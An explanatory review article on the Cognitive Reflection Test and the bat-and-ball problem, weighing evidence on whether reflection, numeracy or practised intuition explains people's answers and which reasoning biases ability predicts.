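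If the CRT predicts biases because of its lures, ordinary mathematics problems should predict biases less well. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020) tested this in *The false allure of fast lures* by giving 24 problems to 252 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Six problems came from versions of the CRT, and the other 18 came from a bank of questions written for a graduate admissions test. The researchers classified an admissions-test question as having a lure if earlier test-takers gave wrong answers at least 10 seconds faster than correct ones.

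Six of the admissions questions met this standard. One was to find the side of a square with a perimeter of 25. The answer is 6.25, but 5 comes quickly to mind. Another twelve questions had no lure, such as one about the price of 9 pies when 15 cost $11.50. Participants also completed reasoning problems and choices that earlier researchers had used to show the value of the CRT. These covered topics including framing, the gambler's fallacy, the effect of sample size, and preferences about risk and delay.

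Scores on five CRT problems and on the five best problems without lures each correlated 0.52 with performance on this set. Across all the problems, how well a problem predicted reasoning depended on how well it distinguished people who were good at the other mathematics problems from people who weren't. The popularity of the problem's lure was unrelated to how well it predicted reasoning.

Attali and Bar-Hillel repeated the study with 1,286 people who were preparing for the admissions test, 567 of whom also did the reasoning tasks. Reasoning scores correlated 0.54 with scores on the CRT problems and 0.48 with scores on the best ordinary problems, a difference that could be due to chance. In both studies, ability on CRT problems and ability on ordinary problems correlated at least 0.90 after correction for measurement error, and they concluded that one mathematical ability was enough to explain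 the answers.

Two details weaken that conclusion a little. The researchers chose the best five ordinary problems from 12 in the first study and from 20 in the second, but the five CRT problems were all they had, apart from one that had not worked as intended. Most of their formal tests also favoured two abilities over one, but Attali and Bar-Hillel considered the improvement too small to matter and noted that large samples can make a trivial difference statistically significant.

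Erceg and colleagues did a similar test with 506 students at the University of Zagreb, using a 10-question CRT and the Berlin Numeracy Test. They added four belief-bias syllogisms, which have a lure but require no arithmetic. In these arguments, a believable conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. An example is "All flowers have petals; roses have petals; therefore, roses are flowers." The conclusion is true, but the premises don't establish it, because something other than a flower could have petals.

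Half the students also did five tasks on biases. The table gives the correlations between test scores and performance on these tasks, corrected for measurement error. A higher number means a stronger tendency for students with high test scores to give better answers.

| Task | CRT | Berlin Numeracy Test | Belief-bias syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the make-up of a group when judging one member | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
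| Trusting many reviews over one colleague's opinion | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Choosing the cards that would test a rule | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Judging which causes of death are more common | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Avoiding the gambler's fallacy | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The Berlin test predicted performance better than the CRT on three tasks and worse on one, and neither test predicted the gambler's fallacy. The correlation between the two tests was 0.93 after correction, so the two were hardly distinguishable in this study. Controlling for the Berlin test reduced the correlation between syllogism scores and judgments about group members from 0.33 to 0.01, and reduced the syllogism scores' other correlations with biases to near zero.

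Erceg and colleagues also applied Campitelli and Gerrans's models to their own data from Zagreb, and the model using numeracy alone explained CRT answers best. Campitelli and Gerrans had found that numeracy explained the answers better when combined with performance on syllogisms, which their model uses to predict who avoids the lure.

Erceg and colleagues don't attribute biases to mathematical skill alone. Scores on the Berlin test accounted for the link between performance on the syllogisms and on other tasks, although neither the syllogisms nor most of those tasks require much calculation. The researchers suggest that all these tests partly measure a habit of working carefully from the start and accepting a slower answer to get a better one. Someone with this habit would do better on both the square root of 19,163 and the bat-and-ball problem. However, the students were more able than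 the general public, and some may have had enough practice to do simple sums almost without thinking, in which case reflection would explain less of their performance.

The contrast between problems with and without lures is also less sharp than it sounds. In Attali and Bar-Hillel's first study, the most common wrong answer made up 38% to 86% of errors on the problems whose lures worked, but up to 45% on the others. They point out that anyone who finishes a sum has to decide whether to check it. If ordinary problems also reward checking, they could predict biases as well as the CRT does partly because they too measure reflection.

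### Trick questions with little or no arithmetic

Another way to separate reflection from mathematics is to use questions that have a tempting wrong answer but require no arithmetic. Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, compiled four such brainteasers into a test called the CRT-2. One says that Emily's father has three daughters, the first two named April and May, and asks for the third daughter's name. The correct answer is Emily, although the sequence of months suggests June.

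In the study, 143 psychology students at the University of California, Los Angeles, took both tests. Only 3% of answers to the CRT-2 were neither correct nor the lure, compared with 11% for the CRT. These figures imply that, among answers that avoided the lure, about 95% were correct on the CRT-2 and about 81% on the CRT. Removing the arithmetic almost eliminated the second step of the two-step model.

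| Correlation with | CRT | CRT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Resisting belief bias | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Denominator neglect | −0.37 | −0.24 |
| SAT scores | 0.59 | 0.38 |

Denominator neglect is the tendency to prefer, for example, a tray with 8 winning marbles out of 100 to a tray with 1 out of 10, because 8 is more than 1. People who did well on the CRT-2 showed less of it and were better at judging syllogisms. The CRT-2's correlation with numeracy was a little over half the CRT's, while its correlations with the two biases were about two-thirds to three-quarters of the CRT's. This is roughly what we would expect if the CRT-2 kept more of the CRT's demand for reflection than of its demand for mathematics. However, the sample of students was small, so the differences between the tests in predicting biases could be due to chance, and the CRT-2's reliability was low (0.51).

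Numeracy still correlated at 0.31 with questions that involve almost no numbers and at 0.47 with the syllogisms, which involve none, so arithmetic can't be the reason. General intelligence, careful reading or a habit of working slowly could help with both kinds of test. So when numerate people avoid a bias, they may be using something other than their skill with numbers.

In *Measuring cognitive reflection without maths*, Sirota, Dewberry and colleagues developed a longer test of this kind, the verbal CRT. It has ten open-ended questions, and according to UBC Sauder's *Verbal Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT-V)*, researchers score the answers as correct, intuitive errors or other errors. *Tell Us What You Really Think*, a study of people thinking aloud as they took the test, opens with a question about a runner who passes the person in second place. Many people think the runner is now first,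 but the runner is second, and anyone who notices the mistake can correct it without calculating anything.

Attali and Bar-Hillel are not convinced that brainteasers like these measure reflection. Other brainteasers bring no answer to mind, such as one that describes a clerk in a butcher's shop who is five feet ten inches tall and wears size 13 shoes, and asks what he weighs (meat). They argue that researchers need to compare puzzles that have lures with puzzles that don't, as the two of them did for mathematics problems, before concluding that the lures matter.

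### Evidence from the adversarial collaboration

Attali and Bar-Hillel later tested their view on a larger scale with Frederick and others, in the study by Meyer and colleagues. Participants answered the CRT-style and ordinary mathematics problems, eight trick questions that needed little or no arithmetic, and questions about their beliefs and preferences.

The researchers used the two mathematical tests together to predict each of the other measures. A coefficient of 0.5 below means that, among people with the same score on one test, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the other test scored half a standard deviation higher on the predicted measure.

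| Measure | CRT-style problems | Ordinary mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Trick questions with little or no arithmetic | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Choices about risk and delay | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Acceptance of evolution and doubt about religion, the paranormal and meaningless aphorisms | 0.29 | 0.17 |

The CRT-style problems predicted every measure better than the ordinary problems did, except numeracy, which the ordinary problems predicted better. The CRT-style problems still improved the predictions after the researchers adjusted the ordinary mathematics scores for measurement error. The paper, whose authors include Attali and Bar-Hillel, concludes that the CRT is more than a mathematics test.

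The second-chance scores support the same conclusion. They count both the problems that people solved at first and those they corrected later, so they depend much less on noticing an error unprompted. When the researchers compared the two scores as predictors, the second-chance score predicted numeracy far better than the original score did (0.55 against 0.11), but it barely predicted performance on the trick questions (0.08 against 0.48). People who needed to be told about their mistakes on the CRT apparently also tended to miss the catch in questions without arithmetic.

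These results may differ from the earlier ones because the reasoning tasks Attali and Bar-Hillel used in 2020 were closer to mathematics, as they acknowledged at the time. The order of the problems may also have mattered. In their first 2020 study, they mixed CRT problems with ordinary mathematics, which may have made people more inclined to calculate, whereas Meyer and colleagues presented the CRT-style problems first and on their own. The later study was also much larger, so it could detect smaller differences.

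### What a CRT score can show about reflection

*Italian adaptation and validation of the International Cognitive Ability Resource*, a 2026 paper, cites several researchers who still regard the CRT as an intelligence test. The results of Meyer and colleagues make it hard to argue that the test measures only mathematical skill, but they also show that it overlaps heavily with it. After correction for measurement error, the CRT-style problems correlated as strongly with the trick questions as with the ordinary mathematics problems (0.88). A total score can't show whether a person did well through reflection or through mathematical skill.

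It is also unclear what the reflective part is. Frederick defined it as resisting the first answer that comes to mind, while Erceg and colleagues describe a more general habit of care. The second-chance results fit both descriptions, since people who read every problem carefully and people who stop to question the answer "10 cents" would both do well at the first attempt.

For errors on other tasks, the evidence supports different explanations depending on the task. Numeracy and calculation were the better predictors when Sinayev and Peters asked people for consistent percentages, but reflection was the better predictor when Meyer and colleagues asked trick questions that contained hardly any numbers. A correlation between total CRT scores and a bias is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the bias comes from a failure to check.

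## What people think of first: timed and verbal-report experiments

In two-step models of the CRT, people think of the lure first. Frederick had indirect evidence for this. On paper copies of the test, people who answered 5 cents to the bat-and-ball problem had often written 10 cents beside it and crossed it out, but nobody had crossed out 5 cents in favour of 10. He also asked people what share of others would solve the problem. Those who had answered 10 cents estimated 92%, and those who had answered 5 cents estimated 62%. Frederick proposed that the solvers had rejected 10 cents themselves and knew that not everyone would, while those who answered 10 cents thought the problem too easy to miss.

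Neither finding shows how many solvers thought of 10 cents first. People who never thought of it would have nothing to cross out, and someone who saw the right answer at once might still realise that 10 cents is tempting and expect others to give that answer.

Frederick's other clue was that people do better on the banana-and-bagel problem. However, *How to open the door to System 2* (Bourgeois-Gironde and Van Der Henst, 2009), which Sinayev and Peters cite, reports a later experiment in which most people got problems of that type wrong.

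Response times are also ambiguous. In *Slower is not always better*, correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem took reliably longer than answers of 10 cents. Solvers may have thought of 10 cents and then corrected it. Or they may never have thought of 10 cents, and taken longer because solving an equation takes several steps, while subtracting $1.00 from $1.10 takes one. To find out what people thought of first, researchers need some record of their thoughts before the final answer.

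### People thinking aloud

One way to get such a record is to ask people to think aloud, as Szaszi, Szollosi and colleagues (2017) did with the CRT in *The cognitive reflection test revisited*. In 77% of the correct solutions, people started with the correct answer rather than the lure. In 39% of the cases that ended in the lure, people had reflected on their first response but kept it or came back to it.

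Both figures fit poorly with the simple dual-process account, in which solvers correct themselves and everyone else fails to check. The 77% may be too high, though, because someone can dismiss 10 cents or do a little algebra before starting to speak.

Trick questions without arithmetic gave a more conventional result. In the two studies of *Tell Us What You Really Think* (201 participants in total), 69% to 80% of correct answers involved reflection, and 72% to 76% of lure answers did not. People who thought aloud scored no differently from a control group, so the method probably did little to make them more careful.

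Byrd, who worked on those studies, reports that the share of correct answers given without any reflection ranges from about 20% to 80%, with the higher rates on the bat-and-ball problem. Many people who solve that problem, psychologists' usual example of self-correction, may therefore have had no wrong first answer to correct. Byrd leaves open whether these people quickly solve the equation or use some shortcut.

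### The two-response method

Another approach is to demand an answer before people have had time to think, then let them think. *Adieu Bias* describes a typical procedure:

1. The participant briefly sees four dots in a 3 × 3 grid and has to remember where they are.
2. The problem appears, and the participant gives the first answer that comes to mind within a strict time limit.
3. The participant picks out the dot pattern from four options.
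4. The participant answers the same problem again, this time with no time limit and no dots to remember.

The time limit and the dots should both hamper slow thinking. For one type of problem in *Adieu Bias*, the limit was three seconds. The researchers chose it because people in earlier tests needed about that long to read the text, move the mouse and click.

Each person's pair of answers falls into one of four patterns.

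| First answer | Final answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | The person didn't check, or checked badly, or couldn't find the right answer |
| Wrong | Correct | The person corrected a bad first answer |
| Correct | Correct | The person had the right answer almost at once |
| Correct | Wrong | The first answer was a lucky guess, or further thought did harm |

If solving the problem always means overcoming the lure, nearly everyone who finishes with the correct answer should have started with a wrong one. Suppose 100 people try the problem, and 75 are wrong both times, 8 go from wrong to correct, 14 are correct both times and 3 go from correct to wrong. Of the 22 people who finish with the correct answer, 14 (64%) had it from the start. Researchers can calculate this percentage from real data to see how much of the success comes from correction.

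In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) concluded from seven studies that correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem are often intuitive. More correct final answers followed a correct first answer than a wrong one. In the earlier *Fast logic?*, they found the same pattern in other reasoning problems, across four experiments that used several methods to try to keep slow thinking out of the first answer.

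These results are about the minority who succeed. Most people in such experiments give the lure at first and give it again after unlimited time to think. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, found that both first hunches and considered answers stayed mostly wrong even when people saw the same kind of problem many times.

### Two quick answers at once

In *What makes us think?*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2015) suggest that one problem can bring several answers to mind, some more easily than others, which may explain how a correct answer can arrive so quickly. In one of their problems, a researcher picks Paul at random from a group of 995 nurses and 5 doctors. Paul lives in a posh suburb, speaks well and puts a lot of time into his career. The task is to judge whether he is more likely to be a nurse or a doctor.

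The description suggests a doctor, while the numbers (the base rates) suggest a nurse. Nurses outnumber doctors by 199 to 1, so the description would have to be 199 times as likely to fit a doctor as a nurse for the two to be equally probable. Most people go by the description, but they take longer than when the numbers and the description agree, which suggests that they noticed the numbers anyway.

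In this model, thinking has three stages. Quick answers come to mind, the person may notice that they conflict, and noticing a conflict sets off slower thinking. The person may then replace the easiest answer or look for reasons to keep it. People can thus go wrong by missing the conflict or by noticing it and defending the wrong answer. Bago and De Neys similarly propose that people have two intuitions, a more obvious one and one based on rules they have learned well, and that the stronger becomes their first answer.

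### Doubts about the method

A three-second limit is too short for most people to set up an equation, but someone who does mental arithmetic every day may still have time to calculate the answer. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, similarly questions whether Bago and De Neys stopped slow thinking from contributing to the first answer.

Meyer and Frederick found that people who solve the bat-and-ball problem take much longer over it than those who don't, and that time limits and memory tasks greatly reduce success, according to CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*. The effect of time limits suggests that many solvers don't think of the correct answer, 5 cents, right away, although people in a hurry may also misread the question.

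In *Does the Cognitive Reflection Test Work with Chinese College Students?*, students averaged 87% accuracy on bat-and-ball problems with pen and paper and 68% in an experiment that introduced time pressure. The two experiments differed in other ways, but within the second one, students with a time limit gave more lure answers than students without one. Even the 68% average is far above the success rates in Western samples without a time limit. More practice with arithmetic or having seen the problem before could explain this difference.

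Guessing could also produce correct first answers, especially if people choose from a short list. Researchers check for this with control problems in which the quick answer is right. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00, and people find the price of the ball. People who guessed at random would do equally well on the control and standard problems. The Psychologist reports that Bago and De Neys's participants responded quite differently to the two kinds, so they weren't simply guessing.

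Repetition is a more serious problem, because participants usually solve several versions of the bat-and-ball problem with different objects and prices. If someone works out the first version slowly and then uses the same method on seven more, seven of the eight correct final answers will follow a correct first answer, even though the person needed slow thinking to find the method. Meyer doubts the evidence for intuitive solutions because many of them came from later trials. He distinguishes having an intuition from quickly applying a newly learned method.

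Raoelison and De Neys's results partly support this concern. The few participants who learned to solve the problem during the experiment gave correct first answers on the versions that followed. But learning was rare, so it can't have produced correct first answers in many people. *Extensive Repeated Practice Cues Intuitive Insight into the Bat-and-Ball Problem* reports another experiment, in which the two researchers gave people 100 versions. Those who learned to solve the problem were as likely to do so through a sudden insight as through careful thought.

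People may also have learned the method before the experiment, since the problem is well known. Even if the prices are changed, they can still remember to halve the obvious answer.

### Whether able people have better first answers

Able people might do well on trick problems because correct answers occur to them quickly, rather than because they are better at catching wrong ones. Thompson and Johnson found an early sign of this in a 2014 study that asked people for a quick answer and then a slower one on four types of reasoning problem. Intelligence was correlated with success on both answers.

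Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues tested the idea in *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (2018) with a method borrowed from the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. The word "red" in blue ink slows them down, because they can't help reading it. By the same logic, if people struggle to ignore the statistics in a problem when asked to, the statistics must come to mind without effort.

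In the first experiment, 112 students at the University of Saskatchewan judged 64 arguments. On half of the trials they said whether the conclusion followed logically, and on the other half whether it was believable. Sometimes logic and believability conflicted. For example, "some cannons are weapons" is believable, but it doesn't follow from "all cannons are pooblings" and "no pooblings are weapons".

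The second experiment gave 224 students 24 problems like the one about Paul. They estimated probabilities, going by the statistics on half the problems and by their beliefs on the other half. After previewing the parts of each problem, half the students had only five seconds to respond.

When logic or statistics conflicted with belief, the least able quarter of students did better when told to go by belief, while abler students did better when told to go by logic or statistics. The instruction made little difference when there was no conflict, so the abler students weren't just worse at judging what is believable. The five-second limit lowered average performance from 75 to 71 on a 100-point scale but didn't detectably change the pattern.

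Students with higher ability therefore seem to have processed the logic and the numbers whether they wanted to or not. Students at all levels of ability performed about equally well when judging by belief. The abler students were much better at judging by logic or statistics, and they found judging by belief harder.

Students missed the time limit on 27% of the timed trials, and the researchers excluded those answers. When they included the late answers, the pattern in the timed group fell just short of statistical significance. That weakens the evidence a little, although the pattern was clear in both experiments when students had no time limit.

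The researchers combined an intelligence test, three numeracy questions, the CRT and a questionnaire about open-minded thinking into one score, so the results are weaker evidence about mathematical ability than they might seem. Numerate students may have had better first answers because of their numeracy, their intelligence or their habit of thinking carefully.

The problems were also simple. Anyone can see at a glance that 997 out of 1,000 is nearly everyone. Thompson and colleagues don't expect even very able people to have correct intuitions about harder arguments or problems that require comparing ratios, and expect ability to help there mainly through slow thinking.

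Some psychologists doubt that quick answers like these involve logic. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, a 2025 study, considers whether people instead respond to superficial features that happen to accompany valid arguments, such as a conclusion worded like the premises. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences: All heuristics, no logic*, also from 2025, is more sceptical. A similar doubt applies to the problem about Paul, since a person can answer "nurse" just because 995 is the bigger number. It applies less well to the bat-and-ball problem, because neither 5 nor any number close to it appears in the question.

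Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020), in *The smart intuitor*, directly compared the two explanations in two studies using the two-response method. They tested whether people with high cognitive capacity more often had correct first answers or more often corrected wrong ones. Capacity predicted correct first answers better than it predicted corrections. In *Rethinking Fast and Slow*, Hendrick describes more recent work by Beucler and De Neys with a similar result, in which long deliberation mostly confirmed an answer people already had.

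This comparison is hard to interpret because only people whose first answer is wrong can correct it. If the best reasoners are usually right the first time, they will make few corrections. Able people could therefore be very good at correcting their mistakes even if capacity is only weakly related to the number of corrections.

### How practice could make arithmetic automatic

It may seem unlikely that anyone could solve a pair of simultaneous equations without effort. But practised people don't have to solve them. If two prices have a sum *S* and a difference *D*, the smaller price is

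(*S* − *D*) / 2.

In the bat-and-ball problem, the sum minus the difference (*S* − *D*) is $1.10 − $1.00, or 10 cents, the lure. Meyer and Frederick have evidence that most people reach 10 cents by this subtraction. A person who knows sum-and-difference problems well only has to halve the result to get the correct answer, 5 cents. With enough practice, the halving might become part of the same quick step as the subtraction.

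Thompson and colleagues offer two explanations for why able people give better first answers. They may have practised the necessary computations "to the point of automaticity", or they may be able to do them very quickly. Imposing a time limit doesn't show which explanation is right. If the advantage comes from practice, it should be limited to familiar kinds of problem, but if it comes from speed, it should extend to new kinds too.

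The blog post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018) illustrates how specific such intuitions can be. The blogger claims to hate effortful thought but gets the widget and lily pad problems right without trying, thanks to well-trained intuitions for ratios and exponential growth. The idea that the lilies would take as long to cover the second half of the lake as the first immediately feels wrong. However, the blogger still thinks of 10 cents on the bat-and-ball problem.

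If this is how mathematical practice works, it can protect people from a lure without making them more reflective. An engineer who has solved hundreds of similar problems may answer 5 cents as thoughtlessly as someone else answers 10. Under the two-step model, she counts as having avoided the lure, which makes her skill look like reflection. She would also lose this protection on a trick question about something she hasn't practised.

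Repetition alone rarely produces this kind of skill, and telling people that an answer is wrong doesn't show them how to find the right one. In an experiment with feedback, Raoelison (2019) found that people took longer to respond after learning they were wrong, but did not become significantly more accurate.

### Attempts to dislodge the lure

Meyer and Frederick tested how people respond when they have strong reasons to recheck their answers. Their 59 studies had 72,310 participants, according to the abstract in *Now here’s a tour de force for ya* (2024). If most people miss the bat-and-ball problem because they don't check their answers, a warning should help a lot.

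Warning people about the problem helped only a little. *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), a post on an economics blog, describes five experiments in which 3,219 people saw the problem either alone or with one of four warnings. In one experiment, telling people to be careful because many miss the problem raised the success rate from 13% to 23%. Across the experiments, the effects of the warnings ranged from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 17.

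The researchers then printed a hint beside the answer space, saying that 10 cents was not the answer. In eight experiments with 7,766 people, the hint raised the success rate by 16 to 23 percentage points, but many people still failed. Meyer and Frederick call people "reflective" if they solve the problem unaided, "careless" if they solve it only after the hint, and "hopeless" if they don't solve it even then.

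The simple dual-process account describes the careless, who could find the answer and just needed a reason to look for it. The hopeless are harder to classify, because some may be unable to do the algebra while others may not want to spend any more time on it.

Meyer and Frederick tested two stronger hints on a version of the problem in which the bat and ball cost $110 together and the ball costs $5. When they asked people to consider whether the answer could be $5, 31% got it right, more than twice the usual rate. They told another group that the answer was $5 and asked them to enter the number 5, but only 77% did.

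Copying a number takes no mathematics, so some of the remaining 23% were presumably not reading the question. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) suggests that some people may have been joking and that paying for correct answers would have been better, but describes this as an unlikely explanation for the results. A rough adjustment supports that judgment. If 23% of people in surveys like this are inattentive and never answer correctly, the 31% who succeeded after considering $5 are about 40% of attentive people, so most attentive people would still have got it wrong.

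Another experiment shows that difficulty with arithmetic doesn't explain why people fail to catch their mistake. Meyer and Frederick told some people that a bat cost $100 and a ball cost $10, and asked whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone thought so. Other people first had to solve the bat-and-ball problem, and most of them gave the same two prices. When asked whether those prices differed by $100, three-quarters of the people who had given them tried to justify the claim that they did.

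These people could surely subtract 10 from 100. They were also looking at the calculation that would have exposed their mistake, so we can't say that they never saw a need to check. They seem to have changed the check to fit the answer they had already reached. Mathematical ability would not obviously prevent this, because almost everyone can do the subtraction, although people with more practice might trust the subtraction over their first answer.

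Meyer and Frederick suggest that people check their answer only roughly and accept it if it is about right. If the bat costs $1.00 and the ball 10 cents, the difference is 90 cents, close to the required $1.00. The lure becomes less plausible as the required difference shrinks. Suppose the total is still $1.10 but the bat costs only 60 cents more than the ball. The same quick subtraction makes the ball 50 cents and the bat 60 cents, a difference of just 10 cents. As Meyer and Frederick reduced the required difference, people slowed down and the success rate rose from 14% to 57%.

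A rough check could also explain why people do better on the banana-and-bagel problem. Subtracting the 13-cent difference from the 37-cent total gives 24 cents for the bagel and leaves 13 cents for the banana, which is supposed to cost more. Even a careless reader may notice this error. Frederick attributed the better results to numbers that invite more computation, but people may well think of 24 cents first and then reject it.

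## Which reasoning biases numeracy and intelligence predict

Most of the best-known biases concern probability, evidence or choice. Few of the tasks that test for them involve an equation like the one in the bat-and-ball problem, and many require little or no arithmetic. Researchers have given the same people a range of these tasks and tests of numeracy or intelligence to find out which errors more able people avoid.

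### Three problems about probability

In the Linda problem, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about discrimination. They decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the feminist bank teller, because the description sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller.

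That answer can't be right. Suppose 1,000 women match the description and 20 of them are bank tellers. The feminist bank tellers are among those 20, so there can't be more than 20 of them. In general,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and because the last term is never greater than 1, the combination is never more likely than A alone. Choosing the combination is the conjunction fallacy. Sinayev and Peters tested the same rule with their question about trips to the dentist, but without a character sketch to make the wrong answer attractive.

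The medical-test problem takes more work. A disease affects 1 in 1,000 people. A test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If someone picked at random tests positive, how likely is that person to have the disease?

A tempting answer is 95%. But among 100,000 people, 100 have the disease and all of them test positive, while 5% of the 99,900 healthy people, or 4,995, test positive too. Only 100 of the 5,095 people with positive results are ill, which is about 2%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

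P(disease given positive) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02.

Someone who answers 95% has ignored the base rate, which is low because the disease is rare. They have also taken 5% to be the share of positive results that are wrong, when it is the share of healthy people who test positive. The problem that asks whether Paul is a nurse or a doctor also tests whether people use base rates, but it needs no calculation.

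Ratio bias, also called denominator neglect, can be avoided with simple arithmetic. If a large tray has 9 winning beans in 100 and a small one has 1 in 10, the small tray is better, because it gives a 10% chance of winning instead of 9%. Many people still choose the large tray. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* cites an experiment in which most people preferred the option with larger numbers even when its odds were only 8 in 100.

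### Biases that intelligent students share

Stanovich and West measured students' cognitive ability by their SAT scores. In seven studies, students with high scores were about as prone as other students to many biases. In a further experiment, however, Stanovich and West found four biases that students with higher scores tended to avoid.

| Bias | What people do | Related to SAT scores? |
|---|---|---|
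| Conjunction effect | Judge a specific event likelier than a general one that includes it | No |
| Base-rate neglect | Judge by a description and ignore how common each group is | No |
| Framing effect | Choose differently when a description changes from gains to losses | No |
| Anchoring | Give an estimate close to a number they have just seen | No |
| Outcome bias | Judge a decision by how it happened to turn out | No |
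| "Less is more" effects | Value a smaller or worse offer above a larger or better one | No |
| Affect biases | Let liking or dread settle a question about risk | No |
| Omission bias | Prefer harm from doing nothing to a smaller harm from acting | No |
| Sunk-cost effect | Carry on with something because they have already paid for it | No |
| Certainty effect | Give extra weight to an outcome because it is certain | No |
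| Myside bias | Judge arguments more favourably when they support their own position | No |
| Denominator neglect | Prefer 9 chances in 100 to 1 in 10 | Yes |
| Probability matching | Vary their predictions to match the odds | Yes |
| Belief bias | Accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable | Yes |
| Matching bias | Test a rule with the cards it happens to mention | Yes |

Corser, Voss and Jasper (2024), in *Do Errors on Classic Decision Biases Happen Fast or Slow?*, asked students to predict six rolls of a die with four red faces and two green ones, imagining that they would win $1 for each correct prediction. Many students predicted four reds and two greens, an error called probability matching. On average, that wins about $3.33 (4 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3), whereas predicting red every time wins $4 (6 × 2/3).

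Skill at arithmetic alone can't explain the pattern in the table. Abler students resisted belief bias better, even though it involves no arithmetic, but they did no better on base-rate problems, which are full of numbers.

### Why comparing separate groups weakens the link

Stanovich and West tested many of the unrelated biases with between-subjects designs, in which each student saw only one version of a problem. Anchoring shows why this design matters. Kakinohana and Pilati (2023), in *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases*, describe an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The average estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

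Each person saw only one number, so people who saw 65 could not know what they would have said after seeing 10. An estimate of 45% breaks no rule by itself, and a statistician would have no more reason than anyone else to recalculate it.

The same is true of the Linda problem when one group judges how likely she is to be a bank teller and another judges how likely she is to be a feminist bank teller. The second group may give higher estimates on average, which is a conjunction effect, but each person judges only one statement, so nobody has made an error in comparing the two.

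Between-subjects designs also make a link between bias and ability harder to detect. When each person sees both versions, researchers can calculate individual bias scores and correlate them with SAT scores. If each person sees only one version, researchers can measure bias only as a gap between two groups, so they have to test whether that gap is smaller among people with higher ability.

Suppose *N* people take part, half in each group, and their answers have a standard deviation of *σ*. The gap between the groups' average answers has a standard error, or likely chance error, of 2*σ*/√*N*. If researchers split the sample into a more able half and a less able half, the difference between the two halves' gaps has a standard error of 4*σ*/√*N*, twice as large. Even if the less able half are twice as biased as the more able half, detecting that difference takes about nine times as many people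 as detecting the bias itself.

Chance is unlikely to explain so many null results in a row. But each study could have missed a modest protective effect, so a finding of "uncorrelated with ability" does not prove that the correlation is exactly zero.

### Mindware, noticing and overriding

To predict when ability will help, Stanovich and West proposed a framework that amounts to three questions, asked in order:

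1. Does the person have the mindware, the learned rule that the problem requires? Someone who has never learned that a combination can't be more likely than one of its parts may think hard about Linda and still get it wrong.
2. Does the person notice that the rule is needed? If not, the first answer stands.
3. Can the person sustain the effort of overriding the first answer? Sometimes this takes no effort, but sometimes a person has to keep a tempting answer at bay while working out another.

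Intelligence tests mostly measure the capacity for that kind of sustained effort. Test takers are told to do their best on problems that plainly need solving, so the tests reveal little about who notices a problem unprompted. The framework therefore predicts a correlation with ability when overriding the first answer takes a lot of effort, or when abler people are more likely to have learned the rule, but little or no correlation when hardly anyone notices a conflict.

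In the ratio bias task, nearly every student knows how to turn 1 in 10 into 10%, so the necessary knowledge, or mindware, is rarely missing. Most people can also see that there is something to compare, because both trays are in view. They then have to compare the percentages without being swayed by the nine winning beans. As expected, students with high SAT scores did this better.

In the separate-groups version of the Linda problem, each person sees only one of the two statements about Linda. Many students know that a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, or would accept this if someone explained it, but a single statement gives them no reason to think of the rule. Nearly everyone fails to notice that it applies, so it makes no difference how well they could have applied it. When people see both statements, they can notice the conflict between the rule and their intuition,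 and ability should begin to matter.

In these terms, failing to calculate means lacking the mindware or being unable to complete the override, while never seeing a need to calculate is a failure to notice. The framework's weakness is that it can explain almost any result after the fact. If a bias is related to ability, researchers can say that overriding was hard, and if it isn't, they can say that people failed to notice. To test the framework properly, they need to measure each step separately.

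If the framework is right, numeracy should help mainly people who also notice a problem and persist with it. Among 216 undergraduates who answered probability problems, numeracy directly predicted better answers only in students who also scored fairly high on general ability and reflective habits of thought.

Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences*, came closer to measuring the noticing step. They gave 250 people seven bias tasks and measured their reasoning ability, how confident they generally were in their answers, and how confident they had to be before acting on one. People did better on the bias tasks if they reasoned well, were less sure of themselves, or demanded more certainty before acting. This fits the idea that doubt prompts checking, though the researchers only measured doubt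 and did not manipulate it.

### The CRT against intelligence tests

If noticing matters and intelligence tests don't measure it, a test that measures it should predict biases better. Toplak, West and Stanovich made this argument for the CRT in 2011. They gave 346 students the CRT, vocabulary and matrix tests from a standard intelligence scale, three tests of attention and working memory, and questionnaires about open-mindedness, superstition and concern for the future.

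The students also did 15 bias tasks, including problems about conjunctions, base rates, framing, sunk costs and denominator neglect. On average, they gave the unbiased answer on 6.9 of them. The researchers combined this score with performance on five logic problems, most of them designed to provoke belief bias.

The CRT correlated 0.49 with the combined score, compared with 0.41 for the two intelligence tests and 0.47 for intelligence and working memory together. Together, the predictors in the final analysis explained 35.6% of the variation in the combined score. The CRT uniquely explained 10.8% of the variation, and intelligence with working memory uniquely explained 7.4%. Another 12.5% was shared between them and can't be attributed to either.

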